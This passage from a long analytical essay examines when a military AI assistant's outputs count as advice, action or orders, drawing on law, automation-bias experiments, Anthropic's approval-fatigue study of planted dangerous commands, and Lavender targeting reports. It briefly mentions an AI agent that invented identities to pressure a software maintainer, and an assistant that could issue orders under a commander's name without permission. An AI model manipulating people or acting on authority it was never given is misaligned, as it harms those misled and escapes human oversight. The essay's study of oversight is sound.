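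US contract law uses a simpler test. The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual" at the time. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, has a very similar definition. Both laws allow such programs to form binding contracts.

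Suppose a brigade's assistant orders fuel from a civilian supplier. If the harness sends the order at once, the assistant fits the definition. If a supply officer reviews each order first, it doesn't, at least for that step. The definition sets no standard for her review, so the second reviewer in the worked example would probably count as much as the first. That suits the definition's purpose, which is to stop a buyer from escaping a contract merely because software agreed to it. But it makes the definition a poor guide to whether anyone would have caught an order for the wrong fuel.

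The US defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes it as a weapon that can choose and attack targets after someone has switched it on, without "further intervention by an operator". The 2023 version of the definition dropped the word "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the newer version defines an operator as a person, so a second AI system can't fill the role.

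The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Horowitz stresses that it doesn't require a human in the loop. The directive also recognises "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which a person watches and can interrupt. These weapons still count as autonomous because they can strike before anyone has reviewed the target. An assistant that sends an order unless an officer objects works in much the same way.

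The directive also treats urgency differently from the FDA. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical attacks are exempt from that review if they target equipment rather than people. A missile may arrive before anyone can assess it, and the people the weapon protects could die if it waited for a check. Lack of time can justify letting a machine act without a check, but its output is still an action rather than advice.

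| Test | What it asks | Would approving an output unread count as a check? |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Did another organisation draw strongly on the score? | Probably not |
| FDA guidance | Does the software enable a clinician to review the basis of its advice? | The test doesn't examine individual approvals |
| Electronic agent | Did a person review the output or act at the time? | Probably |
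| Directive 3000.09 | Can the weapon select and engage targets without further intervention? | Probably, if the operator has selected the target |

All four tests check whether a person reviewed the output. D alone doesn't show this, since a simple program that compared each vehicle's weight with the bridge's limit might score higher on it than any officer. A headquarters should use such programs, but their approval wouldn't turn the assistant's output into advice, because no person would have used it to make a decision.

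Most staff assistants fall outside Directive 3000.09. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover an assistant that turns an unarmed camera or sends a message. This could change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS adds that treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 text.

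The Pentagon has already changed its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates actions. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two arrangements differ under the independent-check criterion because someone monitoring an action may see it only after it has begun.

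### Answers consumed as fact

Some outputs go unchecked because the reader has no way to check them. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) discusses systems "whose answers are consumed as fact". In one example, a sales manager asks a language model which shop sold the most of a product last week. The model writes a database query that she never sees and couldn't read, and if the query adds up the wrong column, the wrong total looks just like a right one. Wu argues that a system that is right 85 per cent of the time, but can't indicate which answers are right, has removed the analyst and "kept the uncertainty".

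The reader may also be another program. An assistant that plans a route using a bridge's weight limit from a second assistant is in the manager's position, and is even less able to notice an odd figure. If the first officer to see the plan sees only the route, the weight limit may never be checked.

Wu's remedy is to have the user check the question instead of the answer. The language model may help work out what the user wants, and ordinary software then restates the request in plain words. Once the user confirms it, software that always turns the same question into the same query fetches the answer. The model is allowed only to phrase the result. If the question doesn't match one the designers have prepared, the system returns no answer.

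In the brigade's case, the officer might read: "You are asking for the northern bridge's current limit for tracked vehicles. Is that right?" She can judge this even if she can't read a database query. Bridges can have different limits for wheeled and tracked vehicles, so a confirmation that left out the type of vehicle could reassure her about the wrong figure. Wu similarly warns that, for financial reports, a confirmation that omits the accounting basis is "worse than no confirmation".

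Wu extends the rule to tool use. A component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. An officer would confirm "send these hours to the neighbouring brigade", and fixed software would carry out exactly that. Wu presents this as an untested hypothesis. The evidence for the original design is also thin. It comes from a system Wu led at Apple that ran for about two years, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for it.

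The design protects better against invented answers than against inattentive officers. Wu concedes that users may give approval carelessly, and that an error in a prepared question would go unnoticed. The design also suits only work in which the same kinds of question recur and a refusal does less harm than an error. Staff officers ask about fuel levels and bridge limits every day, but they may never have asked how to get a particular brigade across a particular river that night.

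### The careful officer and the careless one

Suppose two operations officers in different brigades receive the same recommendation from an AI assistant. One calls an engineer and looks at the road reports before accepting it. The other accepts it without checking, while talking to someone else. By the independent-check criterion, the assistant has advised the first officer and acted through the second. It can't know this, because it wrote the same words to both and nothing in its instructions or tool calls distinguishes the two cases.

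This result is impractical as well as odd. The harness can look up a call's tool and destination in advance, but it can't determine whether an officer will pay attention ten minutes later. So if a rule required the assistant to get permission before acting, neither the assistant nor its designers could tell when the rule applied.

The criterion also conflicts with the view that advice is help with a decision that remains someone else's. An officer who accepts a recommendation because the assistant is usually right may be careless, but she still makes the decision. If her carelessness turned the recommendation into the assistant's action, she could cite her own failure to check as a reason to blame the assistant.

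Applied strictly, the criterion would also count many outputs as actions that nobody thinks of that way. Officers couldn't do their jobs without relying on weather forecasts, road distances and clocks that they don't check, so the assistant would be acting even when it told an officer the time.

### Classifying the workflow

A defender of the criterion can reply that a headquarters should classify repeated workflows rather than individual outputs. In one such workflow, the assistant drafts supply orders, the duty officer reviews them, and the harness sends the ones she approves. The headquarters can measure D for that workflow and decide in advance whether to treat its outputs as checked. An administrator can then put the classification into the harness, so the assistant doesn't need to predict what a particular officer will do on a given night.

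The official tests mostly work this way. The CJEU looked at what banks generally did with low scores, and the FDA looks at a product's intended users and circumstances. A Pentagon software rule that took effect on 8 September 2026 is similar. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the rule treats all AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. The type of change determines the review, so developers don't have to guess which suggestions a colleague will read carefully.

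Eubank, the commander of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that Task Force Lexington asks whether to let an agent do a given task "on its own" or whether a human should still check it. According to MeriTalk, the command watches how the agents perform, retrains them when necessary and gradually gives them more autonomy. Each team of agents "checks in with the human team daily", when people review its work.

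A record of the agents' performance answers only half of the question, because the command also needs to know how well the reviewers perform. If a reviewer's D is zero, the agent is in effect already working alone, and officially removing her would change little except the amount of work and who gets the blame. If her D is 0.75, removing her would let through the four in five wrong outputs that she now stops. A daily review can help the command retrain an agent, but it comes too late to stop a message the agent sent that morning.

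Classifying workflows brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to decide how broadly to define each one. Suppose the first reviewer in the worked example works days, the second works nights, and each sees 200 drafts, 20 of them wrong. Together they reject 17 of the 40 wrong drafts and 18 of the 360 right ones, so D for the whole workflow is 0.375. That figure describes neither shift and hides that nobody is filtering drafts at night. The headquarters could treat the shifts as separate workflows, and then separate quiet nights from busy ones, but each division leaves fewer wrong drafts per workflow for measuring D.

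A more accurate assistant makes it harder to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If it got only one draft in a hundred wrong, a headquarters would need about 2,000 drafts to collect 20 natural errors. Reviewers might meanwhile grow less attentive, so a score from January could be out of date by June. Learning how much people check in practice takes experiments and field data, but until a headquarters has measured how well its own reviewers catch errors in a new or recently changed workflow, it can treat that workflow as unchecked as a precaution.

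With these precautions, the reply works for deciding permissions in advance, but not for establishing what happened in a particular case. Suppose the careful day reviewer takes a phone call and approves one withdrawal order without opening it. Her workflow has a D of 0.75, so headquarters has classified its outputs as checked, but nobody checked this one. An investigator would need to know whether she opened the draft, how long she spent on it and whether she looked at the agency's figures. A log that records only her approval contains none of this.

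## How much independent checking people do

Experiments can reveal more about checking than a log of approvals, because the researchers know in advance which answers are wrong.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether the aircraft in each picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of these ten rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

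Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the suggestion came from an AI, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people who knew almost nothing about AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more background, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not whether they checked it, since someone who switches to a right answer has used the advice well. Many participants also lacked the skill to check anything. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5.

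Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, anyone could check the AI's advice by comparing the picture with a guide. When the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent.

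The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The paper says it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of their rounds, which comes to about 519 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with them. The paper counts 516, and the public's total matches in the same way. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting right advice, and one who kept a wrong answer after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting wrong advice. We can't calculate D, the measure of a reviewer's value, from such figures, and the true share of wrong advice that went unchallenged would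 be higher than 8.3 per cent.

The difference between the cadets and the public is more trustworthy. It remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which were much higher among the cadets, and for background in AI. They credit West Point's training but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

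The cadets also switched about twice as often when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust. But the description was uninformative in this experiment, because the researchers chose right and wrong suggestions at random under both descriptions. An officer who accepts a route because the assistant did well in testing may be acting sensibly, but she hasn't checked the route herself.

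Rejecting a machine's output doesn't prove that anyone checked it either. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

Both experiments made checking easier than it usually is in a headquarters, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a finished draft order has no answer of her own to compare it with. She could choose a bridge herself before reading the assistant's choice, but this would take some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

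### Advice that names a move

An assistant could also leave the choice of bridge open and only warn the officer that it needs care. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in chess and describe the results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it gave only an attention signal, telling players that the moment was critical. In the rest, it gave no help. Despite its name, an action signal is still advice in the sense used for the eight outputs, since the player decides whether to make the move.

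Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals improved the move in question most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals helped less on that move, but players also played better afterwards. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

The researchers conclude that action signals replaced the players' judgment, while attention signals made them think harder. Part of the later decline could also have come about because a move that a player would never have found may lead to a position he doesn't understand, however hard he thinks about it. An officer who accepts the northern bridge without working out why it is better could have similar trouble if a lorry then breaks down on it.

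This experiment can't show whether the players would have caught a bad suggestion, because the AI's moves were extremely accurate. It does suggest that the form of advice affects how much of a decision the person makes. Expert players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players got less. A headquarters might therefore give warnings to experienced officers and recommendations to new ones, although a warning is of little use to someone who has no time to think.

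### Approving an agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and the constant clicking led to "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off, so users are never asked to approve many actions.

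A 97 per cent approval rate looks like carelessness, but most of the requests were probably sound. Suppose that a share p of requests ought to be refused, and that users refuse a share c of those and a share f of the sound ones. The overall refusal rate is then

r = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Since r is 3 per cent, c can be no higher than 3 per cent ÷ p, and it reaches that limit only if users never refuse a sound request. The exact value of c can't be calculated because p and f are unknown.

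| Share of requests that ought to be refused | Most that users could be catching if they approve 97% |
|---|---|
| 1% | All |
| 3% | All |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 15% |

A high approval rate therefore suggests poor checking only if errors are common. If one draft order in ten is wrong, an officer who approves 97 per cent of drafts must be approving at least 70 per cent of the wrong ones. But only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's earlier sample even looked irreversible. If coding agents rarely propose anything dangerous, users could approve 97 per cent of requests and still catch every bad one.

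To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

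This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because everyone who approved the command made a mistake. Anthropic does not report how often the same testers refused safe commands, so their D is unknown. If they refused 3 per cent of safe commands, the overall refusal rate among real users, D would be about 0.11 for the whole group and 0.02 after 50 requests. Both are above zero, so the testers would technically have provided an independent check.

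Anthropic was using the study to argue for its own product. Its auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an officer whose battalions will use the bridge. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who had reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways. On the other hand, the testers could see the dangerous command in the request itself, whereas an officer can't tell that a bridge's weight limit is wrong just by reading a well-written order.

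Real users of Claude Code rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. This is consistent with people engaging more with a proposal about what to do than with the fortieth request to run a command, although plans may also need more changes. If people do engage more with plans, a rule that an officer must approve every tool call would have her reviewing most often when her attention is weakest. She might do more good by examining the plan for the withdrawal before the assistant starts to carry it out.

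Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a substitute for all human review. In an earlier account, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The 13.6 per cent figure reflects how people typically click, and a careful person can do better.

### Messages sent word for word

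People can also hand over a decision to an assistant that only writes text. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. It looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The last category includes handing the assistant a decision that depends on the user's values.

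In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. The assistant wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and users appeared to send the messages with little or no change. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The assistant only gave advice under the boundary criterion, because the user pressed "send", but it acted under the independent-check criterion if the user sent the message without judging it. A user who sends the message word for word may still have judged it. Commanders routinely sign orders that their staff wrote, and one who changes nothing may have read every line. Users' regrets are better evidence that they didn't check, but these come only from users who wrote back about them.

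Severe cases of all three kinds occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could seldom see what users did after a conversation, so this figure doesn't estimate how often assistants direct people's choices. An officer who accepted a route without reading it would also be unlikely to appear in their count, because choosing a bridge doesn't usually involve her personal values.

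Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems. If a headquarters asked its officers how much they liked the assistant, the best ratings could therefore come from the officers who check it least.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim about cursory review in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call said the military knew the system was right only about 90 per cent of the time.

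+972 Magazine attributed its account to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify what they said. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, who said he or she normally spent about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. The same officer said that people often served as a "rubber stamp". The officer was describing his or her own practice, so the figure can't establish an average for the whole military.

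The Israeli military disputed the account. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) paraphrased the military's position as saying that the data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept.

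These accounts are partly compatible because the military's statement describes what analysts must do, while the source described what one officer did. A commander who accepts a low confidence score could also cause wrong strikes, however long each review takes. None of the accounts gives the share of wrong targets that reviewers rejected.

If the officer's description is accurate, the review checked only whether the target was male. That could catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would pass every man wrongly marked as a militant, and spending two minutes on the same check wouldn't have changed that. Calling Lavender's output "advisory" doesn't settle whether anyone checked it.

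### The missing measurement

Nominal approval, in which someone has to agree but doesn't check, is a real problem. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a command they should have refused, so a headquarters can't assume that an approval button provides an independent check. It also can't assume that its own officers will approve advice without checking it. The cadets, who had a guide to compare the advice with and only ten aircraft to identify, resisted most of the wrong advice they received.

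None of these studies measures how often officers who review staff drafts catch planted errors, or how often they send back correct drafts. Aircraft pictures and shell commands are poor substitutes for staff drafts because each presents a single choice, while a withdrawal order contains dozens of times, places and unit names, any of which could be wrong.

A brigade could adapt Anthropic's method during an exercise. After the assistant writes an order, someone other than the reviewer would change one detail and keep the original, so that the altered version never reached a battalion. Some errors should be visible in the draft, such as two units assigned to the same road at the same hour. Others should be detectable only by checking an outside source, such as a wrong weight limit for the bridge. An officer who catches only the first kind is proofreading the order without checking its facts.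 The errors should also appear at different points in a shift, since testing only at the start might not reveal the decline that Anthropic found.

The brigade would need about 100 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points, and more to compare day and night shifts. Officers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual, which would inflate the measured catch rate. Planting a few errors throughout the year would reduce this problem, because officers would never know whether a draft contained one.

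## Whether the output is an order

Under the order criterion, an output is an action if it is itself an order, meaning a directive that comes from someone with authority over the recipient and that the recipient has to follow. For example, an officer can catch every error in a draft order without giving the order. If the draft tells battalions to leave, their obligation to do so begins when someone with authority gives the order, even if no vehicle has moved yet.

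Unlike turning a camera, giving an order can change what a battalion commander must do next without physically moving anything. This criterion therefore depends on how words can create a duty.

### Doing something by saying it

J. L. Austin noticed that some sentences look like descriptions but perform an act. If a person with the right authority says "I hereby appoint you", she makes the appointment by saying so. Austin called such sentences performative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains that a speaker doesn't need the verb, since "You are now Treasurer of the Corporation" can also appoint someone. The verb alone isn't enough either, since a man who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has promised nothing. Similarly, a draft in the officer's private folder may contain the words "I order you to withdraw" although nobody has ordered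 anything.

Austin also separated what a person says from what she does in saying it and from what follows. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Can you pass the salt?" The speaker says the words, makes a request in saying them, and may be passed the salt as a result. Similarly, a commander who says "Withdraw to the river" gives an order in saying it, and the battalion may then withdraw. She has given the order even if the battalion stays put, so the criterion concerns what the speaker does in saying the words, which philosophers call illocutionary force.

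Wording is a poor guide to whether a sentence is an order. Harris and McKinney point out in *Speech-Act Theory* that "You can't park your car there" could describe the local bylaws or give a command. In *Speech Acts of War*, Salt (2004) quotes the message that preceded the charge of the Light Brigade at Balaklava. It began "Lord Raglan wishes the cavalry to advance rapidly to the front", which is grammatically a report of a wish. The cavalry rightly took it as an order but misunderstood which guns to attack.

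### What a valid order needs

Austin divided failed speech acts into misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the act doesn't happen. A passer-by who declares that a liner is now called the *Noam Chomsky* hasn't named it, because he has no authority to. A bet misfires if nobody accepts it. In an abuse, the act happens but falls short of a standard, as when someone makes a promise she doesn't intend to keep. By the same reasoning, a commander who gives an order out of spite has still given an order.

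Applied to a headquarters, this suggests four conditions for a valid order:

- The sender has authority over the recipient and over the matter in question. A brigade commander can't order the brigade next door to clear a road.
- The sender, or someone entitled to act for him, issues the text as an order and not as a draft or part of an exercise.
- It reaches the recipient, who can tell that it is an order.
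- It is legitimate, since soldiers have no duty to carry out a plainly unlawful command.

The list doesn't require the order to be wise, so an order to cross by the weaker bridge can be valid. A valid order stops being binding once the sender withdraws it, whatever the troops have done in the meantime.

People also use "order" for what an armed robber does, though the robber has no authority. Fuiorea, in *Military Speech Acts and Speech Act Verbs*, says that an order can come from any position of power, while a command requires authority "or at least pretended institutionalized power". The robber's victim has a strong reason to comply but no duty to. The order criterion concerns duty, so it needs the narrower meaning, which Fuiorea calls a command. The reference to pretended power will matter when an assistant uses a commander's name.

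### Directives and declarations

John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes, and Salt found military examples of all five. Two of the classes can change what a unit has to do.

"Withdraw to the river" is a directive, an attempt to get the hearer to do something. A directive becomes an order only through the relationship between sender and recipient. Salt also classes a junior officer's request for a helicopter as a directive, but his superior may refuse it.

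"Your platoon is the company main effort" is a declaration, a statement that becomes true because the speaker says it. The main effort is the unit whose task the commander considers most important at that point, and other units support it first. The sentence gives the platoon a better claim on artillery and fuel and obliges the gunners to favour it, even though it doesn't tell the platoon to do anything. Salt adds that the speaker also needs formal authority to make this declaration, because commanders can only nominate units under their own command.

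The criterion should cover any output that imposes or changes a duty by the sender's authority. That includes declarations, which a strict reading would leave out because they aren't directives. Naming a main effort, for example, reassigns the duties of everyone who supports it.

Declarations are also easy to confuse with reports. Suppose the assistant writes on the brigade's status page that the second battalion is the main effort. If the commander decided this an hour ago, the assistant has reported a fact. If he decided nothing, the entry is false, though the gunners may act on it. The entry would be a declaration only if the commander had authorized the assistant to assign that status. The harness would record the same tool call in all three situations.

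### How a draft gains authority

Army doctrine separates the plan, the text of the order and the act of issuing it. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), known as FM 6-0, divides military decision-making into seven steps. The commander approves a course of action in the sixth, and the staff produces and distributes the order in the seventh. A commander who approves the northern bridge therefore hasn't approved every sentence that the staff, or its software, later writes about it, so the finished text needs its own approval.

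The 2014 edition is no longer current. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced a new FM 6-0 and a new FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, which now covers how to write orders.

The opening pages of the older manual show how one person can issue a document on another's authority. A change dated 11 May 2015 carries the words "By Order of the Secretary of the Army", followed by the name of General Raymond Odierno, then Chief of Staff. Gerald O'Keefe, the Secretary's administrative assistant, is named below that under the word "Official", which means he vouches that the document is genuine.

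The commander or an authorised representative signs the original of an operation order, and if the commander doesn't sign it himself, an officer authenticates it. Staff therefore routinely use the commander's name, which is proper when they have permission. The signature block is evidence that somebody authorised the order, but that evidence is weaker when an AI assistant can copy the whole block, including the word "Official", without anyone having given that permission.

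### Whether software can mean what it orders

Some philosophers deny that a language model can perform any speech act. If they are right, an assistant can never give an order, so its output would seem never to count as an action under the order criterion. Most of this debate concerns assertion, the act of stating something as true, so we need to check whether each argument also applies to orders.

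One group of arguments rests on intention. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) cite Gubelmann (2024) for the view that chatbots can't form the intentions that assertion requires, and the observation that chatbots have no interests of their own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have even a literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions.

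Whether this carries over depends on what kind of act an order is. Harris and McKinney sort theories of speech acts into those based on convention, on intention and on norms. They report that even philosophers who favour intention tend to agree with Austin about institutional acts such as christening a ship, which exist only because a society has rules for them. A military order is partly like a christening, because rules fix who may give it and through which channel. It is also like an ordinary request, because one person is trying to get another to do something. If the rules are mainly what make a message an order, an army could decide that a certain message counts as one whatever produced it. The machine's lack of intention would then matter less than whether anyone had adopted such a rule.

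The most elaborate argument against machine speech acts comes from Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, published in 2026. It begins with an example about rain. In the records of the church in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836, rain was 71 per cent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains both, because people pray during droughts and in that region droughts tend to end in rain. On their account,

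P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

Here "do(prayer)" means that someone makes the church pray whatever the weather. Seeing people pray is evidence of rain, but making them pray doesn't cause rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who devised this notation, holds that no system can learn the difference from correlations without starting from some causal assumptions.

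Tiehen concludes that language models, which learn from statistical patterns, don't understand causes. He also holds that understanding what a belief or an intention is requires knowing what causes it and what it causes, and that a speaker performing a speech act has to intend the hearer to respond partly because the hearer recognises the speaker's intention. A model that doesn't understand causes would therefore be unable to attribute mental states to others (it would have no "theory of mind") and couldn't form an intention about anyone's thoughts.

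Tiehen's argument applies to orders more directly than the others do, because one of his main examples is a directive. He imagines a church whose chatbot answers prayer requests with "Please God, make it rain". In his view the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes "Withdraw to the river" would not be giving an order. Tiehen extends the conclusion to directives and declarations, provided that all speech acts rest on intentions about other minds. He acknowledges that it may not follow on some theories that base speech acts on convention, norms or the expression of a speaker's own mental states.

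The evidence on theory of mind is mixed. Tiehen concedes that one researcher found GPT-4 level with six-year-old children in 2023, and that six-year-olds plainly can say things. He replies that the model passed the same tests in a different way, by learning how words such as "belief" occur together. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) supports him to some extent. It looked for a causal model of mental states and behaviour instead of counting right answers, and concluded that GPT-4o, now an old model, lacked one. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to what "having" a theory of mind means, since matching people's answers is only one possible standard.

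Tool use also weakens Tiehen's starting point. Pearl's claim is about systems that learn from passive observation, but developers now train models partly by letting them make tool calls and see the results. A call that changes something and returns the outcome is an intervention in Pearl's sense. This doesn't prove that such a model understands minds, but it removes the reason for thinking that it couldn't. The agent that invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer at least behaved as if it could predict what would sway him.

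### From half an assertion to half an order

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think that suitably trained models may meet the first requirement but that current models fail the second. Williams and Bayne explain why with an example from the paper, a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it has no interests, so losing its reputation isn't bad for it.

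The requirement about describing doesn't fit orders, since "Withdraw to the river" isn't supposed to describe anything. The requirement about sanctions doesn't seem to fit them either, because a king whom no court can punish still gives orders, and the threat of punishment that goes with an order falls mainly on the person who receives it. Armies dismiss commanders for bad orders and have good reason to want someone they can punish behind every order. An assistant has no career to lose, but that alone doesn't seem to prevent its output from being an order.

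Williams and Bayne take a middle position, that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day does part of what an adult does in asserting that they went to the zoo. She may understand some of what she says and have some sense of what her parents know. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots likewise have some of the abilities that assertion requires, or have them to a limited degree.

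The idea carries over reasonably well to requests, since the same toddler can say "book!" to get someone to read to her. It doesn't carry over to authority, because a battalion commander either has a duty to withdraw or doesn't, and a speaker's partial grasp of language doesn't create a partial right to command him. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, object to the idea of partial speech acts altogether because they consider promising and appointing "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Their objection seems too strict for a child's first statements but about right for orders.

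Even an assistant with every mental ability a speaker needs couldn't order a battalion to move on its own authority, because it, like any civilian, has no military rank. Any authority behind the assistant's message has to come from a person, and the dispute about machine minds doesn't settle whether anyone granted it.

### Who answers for the order

A common proposal is that the human speaks through the machine. Williams and Bayne report Green and Michel's example of a police department whose software issues traffic fines. The department has endorsed the outputs in advance, so the fines are its own. Similarly, if a brigade commander tells the assistant to order all units to change radio frequency at midnight, then even if he is asleep at that time, the order is his.

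An order is most clearly the commander's own when the assistant has little to decide. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn distinguish someone who reads out another person's script from a representative who is free to interpret what that person wants. If the commander approves the full text of a withdrawal order, the assistant only delivers it. If he tells the assistant to get the brigade across by dawn and it picks the northern bridge, he ordered the crossing, but it is less clear that he ordered the use of that bridge. Human staff officers constantly fill in such details, and they can do so because the commander has given them permission. He can give or refuse software the same permission.

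Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that this proposal fails for more advanced systems. A person who makes a promise owes it to the person she promised, not to society at large. Löhr accepts that when a customer buys chocolate through Amazon's Alexa, Amazon owes him the chocolate. But he imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. The owner asks it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon can reply that the device is working as advertised and needs time to learn, and the engineers didn't control what it did. Someone seems to owe the owner an apology, but no human is the right one to give it. Löhr would rather extend the notion of responsibility to the chatbot than conclude that it never really speaks.

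Orders add a complication because they mainly bind the hearer. If an assistant issues a withdrawal order that no person intended and a battalion obeys it, it is hard to say whom the battalion owed obedience. It can't owe anything to software, and the brigade commander never asked for a withdrawal.

The excuse that a system is still learning is much weaker in an army than in a kitchen. Whoever decided to connect the assistant to the channel that carries orders can answer for that decision. The tribunal that heard Jake Moffatt's claim likewise held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's words. Löhr could reasonably reply that legal liability isn't the same as what one speaker owes another. A battalion commander who has marched all night for nothing can get an apology from the brigade commander for the faulty connection, but no reasons for the withdrawal, because the brigade commander had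 none.

### Messages of unknown authorship

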